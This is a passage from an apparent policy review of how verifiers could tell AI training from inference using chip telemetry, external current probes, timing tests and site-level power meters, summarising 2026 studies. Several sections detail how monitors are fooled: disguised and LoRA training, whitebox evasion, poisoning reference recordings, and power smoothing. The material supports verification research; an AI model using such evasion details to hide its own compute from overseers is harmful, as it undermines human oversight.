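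The length of a training step also varies during a run, because each step finishes only when the slowest chip does. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports of overheated chips and congested links slowing runs by tens of percent, for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours.

Cluster operators confirm that these power swings exist. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 GB200 chips and a 150-megawatt supply. When one training job occupied most of the chips, their pauses added up to swings that could endanger the grid or damage the site's equipment. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, addresses the same problem.

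Operators therefore have an ordinary reason to smooth out the rhythm in their power draw. Meta's power-smoothing software removed the training pulses completely and reduced performance by less than 3%. Nvidia has built controls into the GB200 that limit how fast its power draw can change and how low it can fall. A verifier who sees no rhythm in a building's power draw cannot conclude that nobody is training there.

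### Reading prompts and generating answers

Inference on a language model has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the prompt at once. This is mostly arithmetic, much like the forward pass in training, and it causes a short peak in power. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip rereads the weights from memory for each token. Decode lasts longer and usually draws less power.

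The same ratio explains the limit on decode. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in two FLOP per token, so serving one user requires one FLOP per byte. An H100 can do 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, since reading the weights once can then produce a token for each of them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, going from 1 to 256 simultaneous requests cut the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72.

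The serving software adds requests to these batches and removes them at every decode step, because prompts arrive at unpredictable times and answers differ in length. Each step has its own short cycle, but the amount of work in it keeps changing. A large service also runs many unsynchronized copies of the model, so their fluctuations mostly cancel out. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model decode as noise spread over a broad range of frequencies, with no steady rhythm, but they have not checked this description against measurements.

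Wang and colleagues' measurements partly support them. The pattern of arriving requests affected the power curve more than any other factor they varied, and bursty traffic left the chips idle between requests. But when they kept a fixed number of requests running, many started and finished at the same time, and new ones replaced them together. Power then rose and fell with a regular period, roughly the time needed to answer one request. Ordinary inference therefore lacks this regular cycle largely because of how people use it.

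### What each channel carries

Besides power, a verifier could measure memory use. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, to hold the weights, gradients and running averages, while inference needs about two. Inference also needs a cache of intermediate results for each conversation in progress. Serving software often reserves most of the remaining memory for this cache when it starts, so full memory does not by itself indicate training.

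Training and inference differ more in their network traffic. Copies of a model that train in parallel have to combine their gradients at every step, and a model with a trillion weights has about two terabytes of gradients at 16 bits each. Inference produces text, and a thousand tokens of it take up a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart point out that a link too slow for gradients could still carry the output of a text service. Training in a single building needs little outside traffic, though, since a data set of 17 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, could arrive over 29 days at about 27 megabytes a second.

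In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) say that traffic between chips helped their detector recognise training on several GPUs. But none of the nine readings they collected measures Nvidia's direct chip-to-chip link, so any help from this traffic must have been indirect.

| Channel | Training a large model | Fine-tuning | Inference for users | Non-AI work |
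|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over time | High, with drops shared by the whole cluster and pauses for checkpoints | Same cycle, usually on fewer chips | Peaks for prefill, lower during decode; follows demand | Steady for bitcoin mining; simulations can have a rhythm of their own |
| Memory | Weights, gradients and running averages | The same, or much less if few weights change | Weights and a cache for conversations | From almost nothing to full |
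| Traffic between chips | Gradients across the cluster at every step | Gradients among fewer chips | Mostly within the group that holds one copy | Almost none for mining; regular exchanges in many simulations |
| Traffic leaving the building | Small, unless the run spans several sites | Small | Continuous requests and replies | Depends on the job |
| Total energy | Set by the size of the run: about 97 gigawatt-hours for 10^26 FLOP on H100s | Usually far less | Grows with use, without a fixed end | Can match any of the others |

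Total energy indicates the amount of training fairly well if the hardware is known. In one set of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on the H200, the energy used in each step rose almost exactly in line with the FLOP they calculated for it.

Energy use is a poorer guide to whether a chip is training or running inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training must use about three times as much energy per token as inference because it does three times the arithmetic. That is reasonable for prefill but not for decode. For a model with 8 billion weights, an H100 needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights and generate one token for a single user, but it can train on a token in about 0.12 milliseconds. Even at half the power, an H100 serving one user would use about 20 times as much energy per token as one that is training.

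### Work that blurs the line

Developers often fine-tune only a small part of a model, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The backward pass still carries gradients through the frozen layers but doesn't compute gradients for their weights, so it does about as much arithmetic as the forward pass instead of twice as much. If the added weights amount to 1% of the model, the weight update and gradient exchange handle only about 1% as much data as in full fine-tuning.

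Gargiulo and Kulp found that LoRA training was harder to recognise because its update left a shorter trace. Average power does not help identify it, since Wang and colleagues measured similar levels for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Bulk offline inference can look like training. When a company runs a model over millions of stored documents, no user is waiting, so it can use large batches of equal size and start them together. Kimpson and colleagues expect the repeated forward passes and data transfers to produce a cycle like that of training. They expect the same from servers that only run prefill under a steady load. Neither workload exchanges gradients or updates weights, so measurements of memory and traffic could distinguish them from training where power measurements might not.

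Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines inference and training. The model generates many attempts at a task, which is ordinary inference with prefill and decode. A program or another model scores the attempts, and an ordinary training step then makes the successful ones more likely. If the same chips do both, their power draw alternates between the two signatures. An operator can also divide the work, so that some chips only generate attempts and others only update the weights. The generating chips then look like an inference service with few outside users, except that they receive new weights after each round of updates. The recordings by Wang et al., Gargiulo et al. and Rahman et al. do not include reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how distinct these patterns would be in practice.

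When a model trains on its own output, generating that output can take up most of the chips' time. If the model trains once on every token it generates, and the chips reach 5% of their rated speed during decode and 40% during training, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP (two of the eight per weight for each token) but about 73% of the chip time. An agreement that limited training would have to state whether this generation counts as training. Otherwise, an operator could truthfully declare nearly three quarters of its chip-hours as inference while it trained a new model.

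## How well can sensors on a single chip tell training from inference?

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected a verifier to struggle to classify a chip's work from measurements such as power draw if a state was trying to hide that work. They were more hopeful if the operator gave temporary access to its code, because the verifier would then have correctly labelled examples. Researchers have since tested this kind of classification on real chips in four studies published in 2026.

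Two of the studies use a classifier, a program that researchers fit to labelled recordings of different kinds of work. It assigns each short stretch of a new recording, called a window, to a category. It can miss training or flag permitted work as training. The second error matters as much as the first because most of the chips a verifier watches will be doing permitted work.

### Ordinary work

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the chip, and none of them contains weights or training data. The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, with up to eight chips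 working together. Of these, 867 were training (nearly half of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, rendering and physics simulation.

The classifier calculates 166 statistics for each 30-second window, such as the average power, how much the power varies and whether its pattern repeats. It is a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which applies its own series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics and then votes. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

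The statistics about change over time were necessary. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a simpler test, which measures only how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. On an H100, they ran 286 borderline cases that involved no training, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. The prefill phase of inference had almost exactly the same ratio as training.

The 98.2% is slightly high because the data used for fitting could include other runs of the same workload. When Rahman and Tajdari held back every run of a workload, accuracy on undisguised work was 97.6%. The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware, scoring above 99% on each of nine GPU models when fitted to the other eight. But a classifier fitted to a single consumer card often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, so a verifier needs examples from a variety of hardware.

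Gargiulo and Kulp measured one H200 from outside with a current probe. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models (4 to 21 billion weights) and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 55%. Accuracy fell by only two percentage points when they kept one in 256 of the probe's readings, so a much cheaper instrument might be good enough.

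Both studies tested only some kinds of inference. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a service answering many users at once, as inference clusters normally do. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference runs consisted only of forward passes like those in prefill, without the decoding that produces an answer. Neither team tested more than one server, whereas states would want to limit training runs that use thousands.

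The studies also differ in what the verifier has to trust. On today's chips, an operator who controls the software can report false readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from forgery. Rahman acknowledges this problem in a funding proposal, Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, and plans a test rig with external heat, sound, magnetic and current sensors. A probe owned by the verifier avoids this weakness because the operator can falsify its readings only by changing the workload. But someone has to install the probe next to the chip and prevent tampering, which probably requires a permanent presence on site.

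### Disguised training

An operator hiding a training run would try to make it look like something else. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round, they devised disguises to defeat the current classifier, then refitted it with those disguises among its examples. The original classifier caught only 0% to 11% of the training under the three most effective disguises. After refitting, it caught every disguise it had examples of.

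A verifier will not have examples of every disguise, so it is more useful to test the classifier on disguises left out of the data used to fit it. Average detection was 95.2% for the 18 families of disguise designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% for all 20. (Gargiulo and Kulp give the average for all 20 as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy over the whole collection.) These averages overstate how well the classifier would work in use, because an operator would choose the disguise that works best. Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families, and one disguise that needed no inside knowledge was caught only 59% of the time.

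The other two families used knowledge of the classifier's internal workings. Detection was 87% for one and 43% for the other. Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this would be normal between rival states, because neither would accept a detector it could not inspect, so both would have a copy from the start. That seems right, and it makes 43% and 87% better guides to performance under a treaty than 95%. The post suggests keeping secret only when measurements are scheduled and which chips are sampled.

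Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari designed four families of disguise for it, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of each, even when its training data included no examples of that family. This is encouraging because a large run has to use many chips. But the tests involved at most eight chips in one machine, and the disguises used only standard AI software. An operator who wrote their own low-level code for the chips might hide training better.

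Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 further recordings under four disguises. They tested their classifier on each disguise after fitting it to data that included examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it caught somewhere between 48% and 88%, a range that reflects differences among the 17 models. Adding a rule that looks for the power dip at each weight update raised detection to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the figure does not show how well the rule would work against a disguise they had not anticipated. The rule also raised the false-alarm rate on recordings they had not used to tune it.

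In both studies, the most successful disguise hid LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights added to an existing model. Developers cannot use it to train a large model from scratch, so this weakness would matter less for an agreement that limited only very large new training runs than for one that also restricted changes to existing models.

Disguising a training run also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown for four models, whose training speed fell by 28% to 69%. If the same losses applied to a large cluster, a run that normally takes 29 days would take between 40 and 94. The operator would have to accept the delay or find more chips, and either would give the verifier more opportunities to notice. As noted in the LessWrong post, these burdens deter only an operator who cares about them. A state or group preparing something catastrophic might be willing to wait or buy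 more chips.

Some disguises increased power use elsewhere in the computer, which the chip's own readings did not show. Rahman and Tajdari detected this by putting a cheap commercial smart plug on one desktop computer and comparing the computer's total power draw with the chip's readings. The rest of the machine used about 70 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under several of the disguises, because they gave the main processor extra work.

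### Checking the work against a declaration

A classifier needs examples of training, preferably including disguised training, but nobody can collect examples of a disguise that hasn't been invented. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an alternative proposed by Scher and Thiergart. The operator declares what a chip will do, the verifier records the chip doing it, and any later activity that doesn't resemble the recordings raises an alarm. This makes training harder to hide, because it must look like one particular declared workload, whereas anything that doesn't look like training can fool a classifier.

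The method has four steps.

1. The verifier records the current drawn by the chip during each declared kind of work. In Kimpson's test these were prefill, decode and idling.
2. A program learns what the recordings have in common. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which divides the data again and again at random points. A window unlike the others ends up on its own after only a few divisions, and this gives it a high score.
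3. The verifier makes a second set of recordings of declared work and uses them to set a threshold. Kimpson placed it so that 5% of these windows scored above it.
4. During monitoring, the program scores the latest five seconds of current every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a very small language model, with 168 million weights. On the test day, the chip ran 192 episodes of training during declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. Four were cut off by the end of a recording. For each of the other 188, the monitor's alarm was on at some point during the episode or within five seconds of it. The alarm was already on when 47 of these episodes began. Among the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

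In separate recordings, the check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each of five disguises, without using examples of any of them. Kimpson did not include the LoRA disguise that had worked best against the two classifiers, or adapt any disguise to defeat this check. The margin was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the disguised run that was hardest to detect scored as low as 0.658. Different samples from the calibration recordings could have raised the threshold to as much as 0.641.

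### When the reference recordings are wrong

The method depends on its reference, the two sets of recordings of declared work. Kimpson deliberately corrupted this reference in several ways and found two kinds of failure.

A monitor fails loudly when it raises alarms during declared work. This can happen if the operator declares prefill, decode and idling, but the inspectors record only decode. In that case, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the inspectors can see at once that something is wrong and make the missing recordings.

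A silent failure is worse, because the monitor misses training without raising extra alarms. Kimpson produced one by leaving idle time out of the first set of recordings but not the second. Because the program had not learned what an idle chip looks like, idle windows scored high and raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no extra alarms during declared work. To an inspector, it would have looked the same as a working monitor on an honest operator's chip.

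An operator could cause the same failure deliberately if it got some training into the reference. Kimpson found that a few per cent was enough to make the monitor miss at least one kind of training. The inspectors therefore have to control the recording sessions and know what the chip is doing during them. They also need several sessions on different days. In a rougher test, a monitor using a reference made from a few minutes of decode flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same session. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors can check each warhead against a template but first have to establish that the template is genuine.

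A verifier can detect a silent failure with a control test, by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all such training, while the one that failed because of the idle recordings flagged 0.17%. But ordinary training is too easy a test. In one of the corrupted cases, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but none of the training that used the hardest-to-detect disguise. The control therefore has to be training disguised to resemble declared work as closely as a cheat's would. The verifier needs these examples only to test the monitor, so it can add new ones without refitting the monitor.

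### "Is this training?" or "Is this the declared work?"

Kimpson also used Gargiulo and Kulp's method to fit classifiers to their recordings, then applied those classifiers to the new recordings. This allows a rough comparison of the two approaches on the same work.

| Work on the chip | Classifier fitted to ordinary work | Classifier also fitted to disguised training | Declared-work check |
|---|---|---|---|
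| Undisguised training | 100% flagged | 100% | 100% |
| Hardest of three disguised runs | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% | 0.6% |

Adding disguised examples let the classifier catch the run it had missed, but it then flagged every window of permitted prefill. A verifier could not have foreseen either problem from the fitting data. Differences in equipment may explain some of the errors, since Kimpson's version of the method reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, compared with their 97%. The declared-work check also had an advantage on prefill, because its fitting data included the windows in that row.

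When Kimpson fitted a classifier to recordings from the monitored chip itself, including its declared work, the classifier also found all 188 episodes. It flagged 1.5% of declared decode on the test day, compared with 0.6% for the declared-work check. So most of the difference between the two approaches comes from how well their examples cover the work on the chip. A verifier can, at least in principle, get a complete list of declared work from the operator, but no operator will also list all its disguises.

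A classifier's alarm means that the chip appears to be training, which is close to what an agreement might forbid, whereas an alarm from the declared-work check means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. During 57 minutes of busy non-AI work, Kimpson's check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. The check also flagged a run that performed training steps but discarded every weight update, so its alarm is not evidence that anyone trained a model. Kimpson compares the check's alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

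The choice between a classifier that separates training from inference and a check against declared work depends on the rule and the site. If an agreement allows training up to some size, a classifier will flag permitted runs along with forbidden ones, whereas a declared-work check can accept a training run that the operator has declared and the verifier has recorded. But the check requires a reference for every kind of work. That seems manageable for a cluster that serves a few models, and much less so for a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like. Kimpson tested only three kinds of declared work from one model and did not measure how the effort grows as more kinds are added.

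A related study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, fitted a check only to recordings of training. When fitted to examples from the Llama family of language models, the check classed training of another family, Qwen, as similar. Inference and the training of an image-recognition network were clearly different, while training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. A check like this could support an operator's statement that a chip was training a language model, but it could not establish which one, because Llama and Qwen looked so similar.

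### A chip that nobody trusts

All these methods assume that the verifier can trust some measurement from the chip or from a probe. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, asked what a verifier could learn if the operator controlled both the chip and its host computer. In their method, the verifier gives the chip work to do and times the replies.

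In the first type of test, the verifier keeps sending puzzles that the operator cannot prepare for. Some need a lot of memory, some are long chains of steps that the chip must do in order, and some are large matrix multiplications. A chip that is busy with something else takes longer to solve them. Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles beside language models on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the smaller, older T4, and larger models generally delayed the replies more. The puzzles also slowed the legitimate work and increased the power draw, which would be a serious drawback if an operator had to run them all the time.

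In the second type of test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a result that depends on the data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the reply arrives more than 350 milliseconds later, which is easy to see. A model with 72 billion weights did not fit on the chip alongside the data, so running it caused the delay. The test barely slows other work between requests, but it also takes most of the chip's memory away from honest operators.

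An H100 normally has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the test leaves 20 free. At 16 bytes per weight, that is enough to train a model with about 1.25 billion weights on a single chip. But a large run spreads its model over many chips. A model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, which would fit in the spare memory of 800 chips, ignoring the working space that training also requires. The test would therefore make a large run slower and more awkward but would not prevent it.

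Monfared and colleagues did not try to distinguish training from inference, and all the language models in their contention tests were running inference. They give no false-alarm or miss rates and leave the choice of thresholds to later work. Their method can identify the model of a chip but not the individual chip, so an identical chip elsewhere could respond in its place. The tests seem best suited to a narrower job, such as checking that chips declared idle are idle.

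### From one chip to 100,000

An error rate that sounds low for one chip can overwhelm the inspectors of a large cluster. Suppose that 100,000 chips are all serving users and nobody is training on them. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% gives

100,000 chips × 2,880 windows × 0.0306 ≈ 8.8 million false flags a day,

or about a hundred every second.

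If 1,000 of those chips were secretly training, without disguising the workload, the classifier would correctly flag about 2.8 million of their windows a day. It would also flag 8.7 million windows from the other chips, so three flags in four would be wrong. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97% of the flags were right because most of their runs were training. Requiring more of the 400 trees to classify a window as training before flagging it would reduce the false flags but miss more real training.

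Kimpson's alarm rule requires three flagged windows out of five, which filters out some isolated errors. It still produced one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idling. At that rate, 100,000 idle chips would produce about 290,000 false alarms a day. The rule produced no false alarms during declared decode, but Kimpson had only 28 minutes of it on the test day. That is too little to rule out a rate of about six an hour, or some 15 million a day across 100,000 chips.

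The verifier therefore has to pool the classifier's results over longer periods and over many chips. A chip running only inference would be wrongly flagged in about 88 of its 2,880 windows a day (3.06%). If the errors were independent, it would almost never reach 200 flags. A chip whose training is so well disguised that the classifier catches only 43% of windows would be flagged about 1,240 times a day. A threshold of 200 flags a day would therefore clear the first chip and catch the second. Kimpson and colleagues found that pooling over a day reduced both misses and false alarms in simulated power readings for a whole data centre.

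Pooling results across chips is faster. In a group of 5,000 chips running inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 150 as training in any window. If all 5,000 were training under the same disguise, it would flag about 2,150. A detector that is unreliable on one chip could expose a large run within a minute if its mistakes on different chips are unrelated.

A classifier's errors are probably not independent across windows and chips. If it mistakes a certain job for training, it is likely to do so in every window and on every chip that runs the job. Among 100,000 chips, a false-alarm rate of 3% could then mean that the same 3,000 chips raise alarms all day and the rest never do, and no amount of pooling would clear the 3,000. The classifier that flagged all of Kimpson's prefill and none of the decode behaved this way. Misses can also be correlated. In every window, the classifier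 fitted only to ordinary work caught the same two of Kimpson's three disguised runs and missed the third. An operator who found the third disguise could use it on a whole cluster.

Once inspectors have investigated a job and found it harmless, they can stop it from causing repeated false alarms by adding it to the classifier's examples or to the reference for declared work. Repeated misses are more dangerous because nothing prompts an investigation, so both the classifier and Kimpson's check need regular control tests with disguised training.

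None of the four studies measured how errors are distributed across thousands of chips. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, another LessWrong post, proposes that publicly funded computing centres publish their chip readings with a record of what each chip was doing. AI companies have large clusters but are unlikely to release such records, while most independent researchers have only a few chips. The post suggests starting with Alps, a Swiss cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips on which researchers trained the open model Apertus. Its readings could show whether false flags on real workloads are scattered or come from the same few jobs. They would be less useful for studying misses, because centres that volunteered would have no reason to disguise their workloads.

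## What can a power meter on a whole data centre reveal?

A verifier could put one meter on the cable that supplies the building instead of pooling results from 100,000 separate sensors. Inspectors could add the meter to an existing data centre and seal it against tampering, and it would stay outside the operator's control. But it would give much less detail than a sensor on a chip. A practical meter might take ten readings a second, a millionth of the rate of Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, and each reading would give only the total power used by every chip, fan and pump in the building.

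The verifier could use these readings to try to tell whether a large training run is under way, or to estimate how much undeclared work of any kind the data centre could have done. Kimpson and colleagues studied both uses in 2026, and their results were much more encouraging for detecting large training runs.

### Following a rhythm that wanders

The chips in a large training run pause together at every step to exchange gradients, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. A verifier can look for this rhythm in the spectrum of the power record, which shows how much of the variation happens at each frequency. A regular rhythm appears as one sharp peak. In real runs the length of a step varies, so the peak moves, and a test for a fixed frequency misses it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a tracking method from gravitational-wave searches and passive sonar, which follows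 the changing hum of a ship's engine.

The tracker works through five minutes of readings in four steps.

1. **Cut the record into frames.** Each frame lasts 16 seconds and overlaps the next by half, which gives 36 frames.
2. **Take the spectrum of each frame.** A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are one sixteenth of a hertz (cycle per second) apart. The tracker uses the 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
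3. **Measure how much each bin stands out.** The program divides the power in a bin by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. An ordinary bin gets about 0, and a bin with 20 times the median gets 3. Because every frame has its own median, a general rise in the building's power does not look like a rhythm.
4. **Find the best path.** A path occupies one bin in each frame. The program looks for the path that stays on strong bins without jumping around.

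The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where N is the number of frames, k_j is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and L is the strength calculated in step 3. The first sum adds up the strength along the path, and the second counts the bins that the path moves between frames. The penalty for each bin moved is λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. "Max" means that the program takes the path with the highest result.

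Suppose a line has a strength of 3 in every frame. If it stays in the same bin, V is 3. If it moves by one bin from each frame to the next, the path incurs 35 penalties and V is 3 − 35/36, or about 2. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the program does not have to try them all. The best path to a bin must extend the best path to some bin in the previous frame, so the program can use the Viterbi algorithm to find the best path frame by frame.

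Even random noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold score for deciding whether a path indicates a large training run. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of records without a large training run exceeded. In one simulated record of inference, the best path scored 0.73.

The tracker was tested on simulated power records, for lack of real ones from an AI data centre. In each record, one large job used 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The large job was training in half the records and inference in the other half. The tracker detected the large training run every time when the rhythm of its power use wandered by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of the time when it wandered by 1.5 hertz, the largest amount tested. A standard test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of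 runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23% of those whose rhythm wandered by 0.4 hertz.

### The meter it would take

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second lowered it to 32%, however often the meter reported. If the power rises and falls once a second, every one-second average contains one whole cycle, so the averages are all nearly the same. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading would need to take about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the search.

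This is a modest instrument, but operators' existing meters may be too slow. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's monitoring system reads critical equipment at most once every three seconds. A verifier would therefore probably have to install its own meter.

A site could also have several meters instead of one. Meta's 150-megawatt site has five buildings, each with 12 main switchboards, so 60 meters would cover it, with about 1,400 chips behind each. Their readings would show roughly where on the site a run was taking place. They would also make it easier to detect a forbidden run that used only part of the site, because the run would account for a larger share of the power at some meters than of the site's total. In a separate simulation where unrelated work drew half of the metered power, Kimpson and colleagues' classifiers recognised a training run every time.

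With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute record, each meter would produce about three false alarms a day. A chip-level classifier could produce millions a day in a large cluster, but even 60 meters would give inspectors more than 170 a day. The verifier therefore has to combine records over longer periods here too.

### Operators who hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, assuming the operator knew exactly how the detector worked. The detector still found at least 95% of the training records at 43 of those settings. A further variant of the most successful disguise hid 73% of five-minute records.

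But a large run lasts for weeks, so it would have to go undetected in thousands of consecutive records. To combine the evidence from these records, the program compares each record's score with 5,000 scores from simulated sites that have no large training run. It keeps a running total, which starts at 1, and multiplies it each time by 1/(2√p), where p is the fraction of simulated scores that are at least as high. A score in the top 1% multiplies the total by at least 5, while a median score multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000. At a site with no large training run, the total tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, provided that the site resembles the simulation and its records are independent.

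When runs used the disguise that hid 73% of records, this test detected 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at honest sites. If the verifier restarted the test every morning, 60 meters would produce roughly 20 to 30 false alarms a year, few enough for an inspectorate to investigate.

The other 13% of runs went undetected for the whole day. For nearly all of them, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for longer would not have helped. Whether a run went undetected depended heavily on its rhythm, which Kimpson and colleagues drew at random. An operator has some control over that rhythm, so one who knew how the detector worked could probably evade detection more than 13% of the time.

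The disguise made the model learn less from the same amount of data, though it did not slow the chips down. In small trials, the operator needed 93% more compute to train a model to the same standard. Adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise reduced this to 81%. If the 93% held for a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, the run would take 56 days instead of 29. The trials used a language model with only 30 million weights, so the extra compute needed at full scale could be quite different. Needing almost twice the compute is a serious obstacle for an operator whose chips are all busy, but less so for a state with spare capacity.

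### When the rhythm is missing

An operator may also remove the rhythm for ordinary engineering reasons, either with software, as Meta did, or with hardware. The rack-level storage in *EasyRider* turns swings that last milliseconds into changes spread over 30 seconds or more. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that buffers up to 10 kilowatts, needs no change to the training software and uses $3,500 worth of parts. At that price, parts for a 140-megawatt cluster would cost about $49 million, a small fraction of the price of 100,000 AI chips.

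Grid rules may make smoothing more common. In July 2026 the US energy regulator ordered NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, to write mandatory standards for data centres by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC had observed "significant oscillations that occur in seconds". NERC and PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, submitted proposals in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes a possible rule under which a data centre may connect to the grid only if its oscillations stay below set limits. To comply, honest operators would smooth out the power fluctuations that the tracker needs.

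Partial smoothing does not always defeat the tracker. When the simulated power supply removed half of the swing around the training rhythm, detection fell by at most two percentage points. When it removed 90% or more at frequencies around one hertz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, and they accept that this would erase the signal at the building's meter. The verifier could then put a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But moving the meter does not help if the smoothing happens inside the chips, as at Meta, because the chips' own power draw is then level.

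Some training has a rhythm too slow for the tracker. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a measured training cycle that repeats about every 20 seconds (0.05 hertz), which is longer than a whole frame. Rhythms too slow to track could be common in the largest runs. For 100,000 H100s training a model with a trillion weights, any batch of more than about 22 million tokens would put the rhythm below the 0.3-hertz limit. The verifier can search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but it then has to watch for longer to collect the same number of frames.

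Training can also run without a common rhythm if groups of chips don't wait for one another at each step. Kimpson and colleagues designed the tracker for synchronised training and did not claim that it would detect other kinds. When they simulated a run whose rhythm drifted and slipped, three other classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of the records.

### When the rhythm is not training

The same three classifiers separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. Kimpson and colleagues then tested them on five workloads that had a regular rhythm but trained no model, including inference requests that arrived in regular waves and an oscillating power controller. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the records from every workload as training.

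A better detector or a faster meter would not solve this, because the power record alone cannot distinguish two workloads that draw power in exactly the same way. The verifier could list the innocent rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers list the vibrations and electrical hums in their own instruments, but it would need access to the site and its equipment to do so. Permitted training is also a problem, because the tracker cannot determine whether a line comes from a small declared run or a large hidden one.

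It is hard to say how often any of this would happen at a real site. Ansari (2026) wrote in April, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training gives false alarms. Studies of single chips have since measured this, but the only figures for whole data centres are still simulated. Ko and Zhu based the training half of the simulation on published measurements and noted that data from the newest data centres were not public. Kimpson and colleagues created the inference half themselves and have not compared it with real records, so the 1% false-alarm rate could be badly wrong in practice.

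*From Servers to Sites* (2026) generates power records for whole facilities from measurements of real inference servers. These records could replace the weaker half of the simulation. Wang and colleagues plan to add measurements of whole facilities and of training runs that use several servers to their public dataset. Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to measure real training on many chips, but they do not yet have the equipment.

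### How much work could be hidden?

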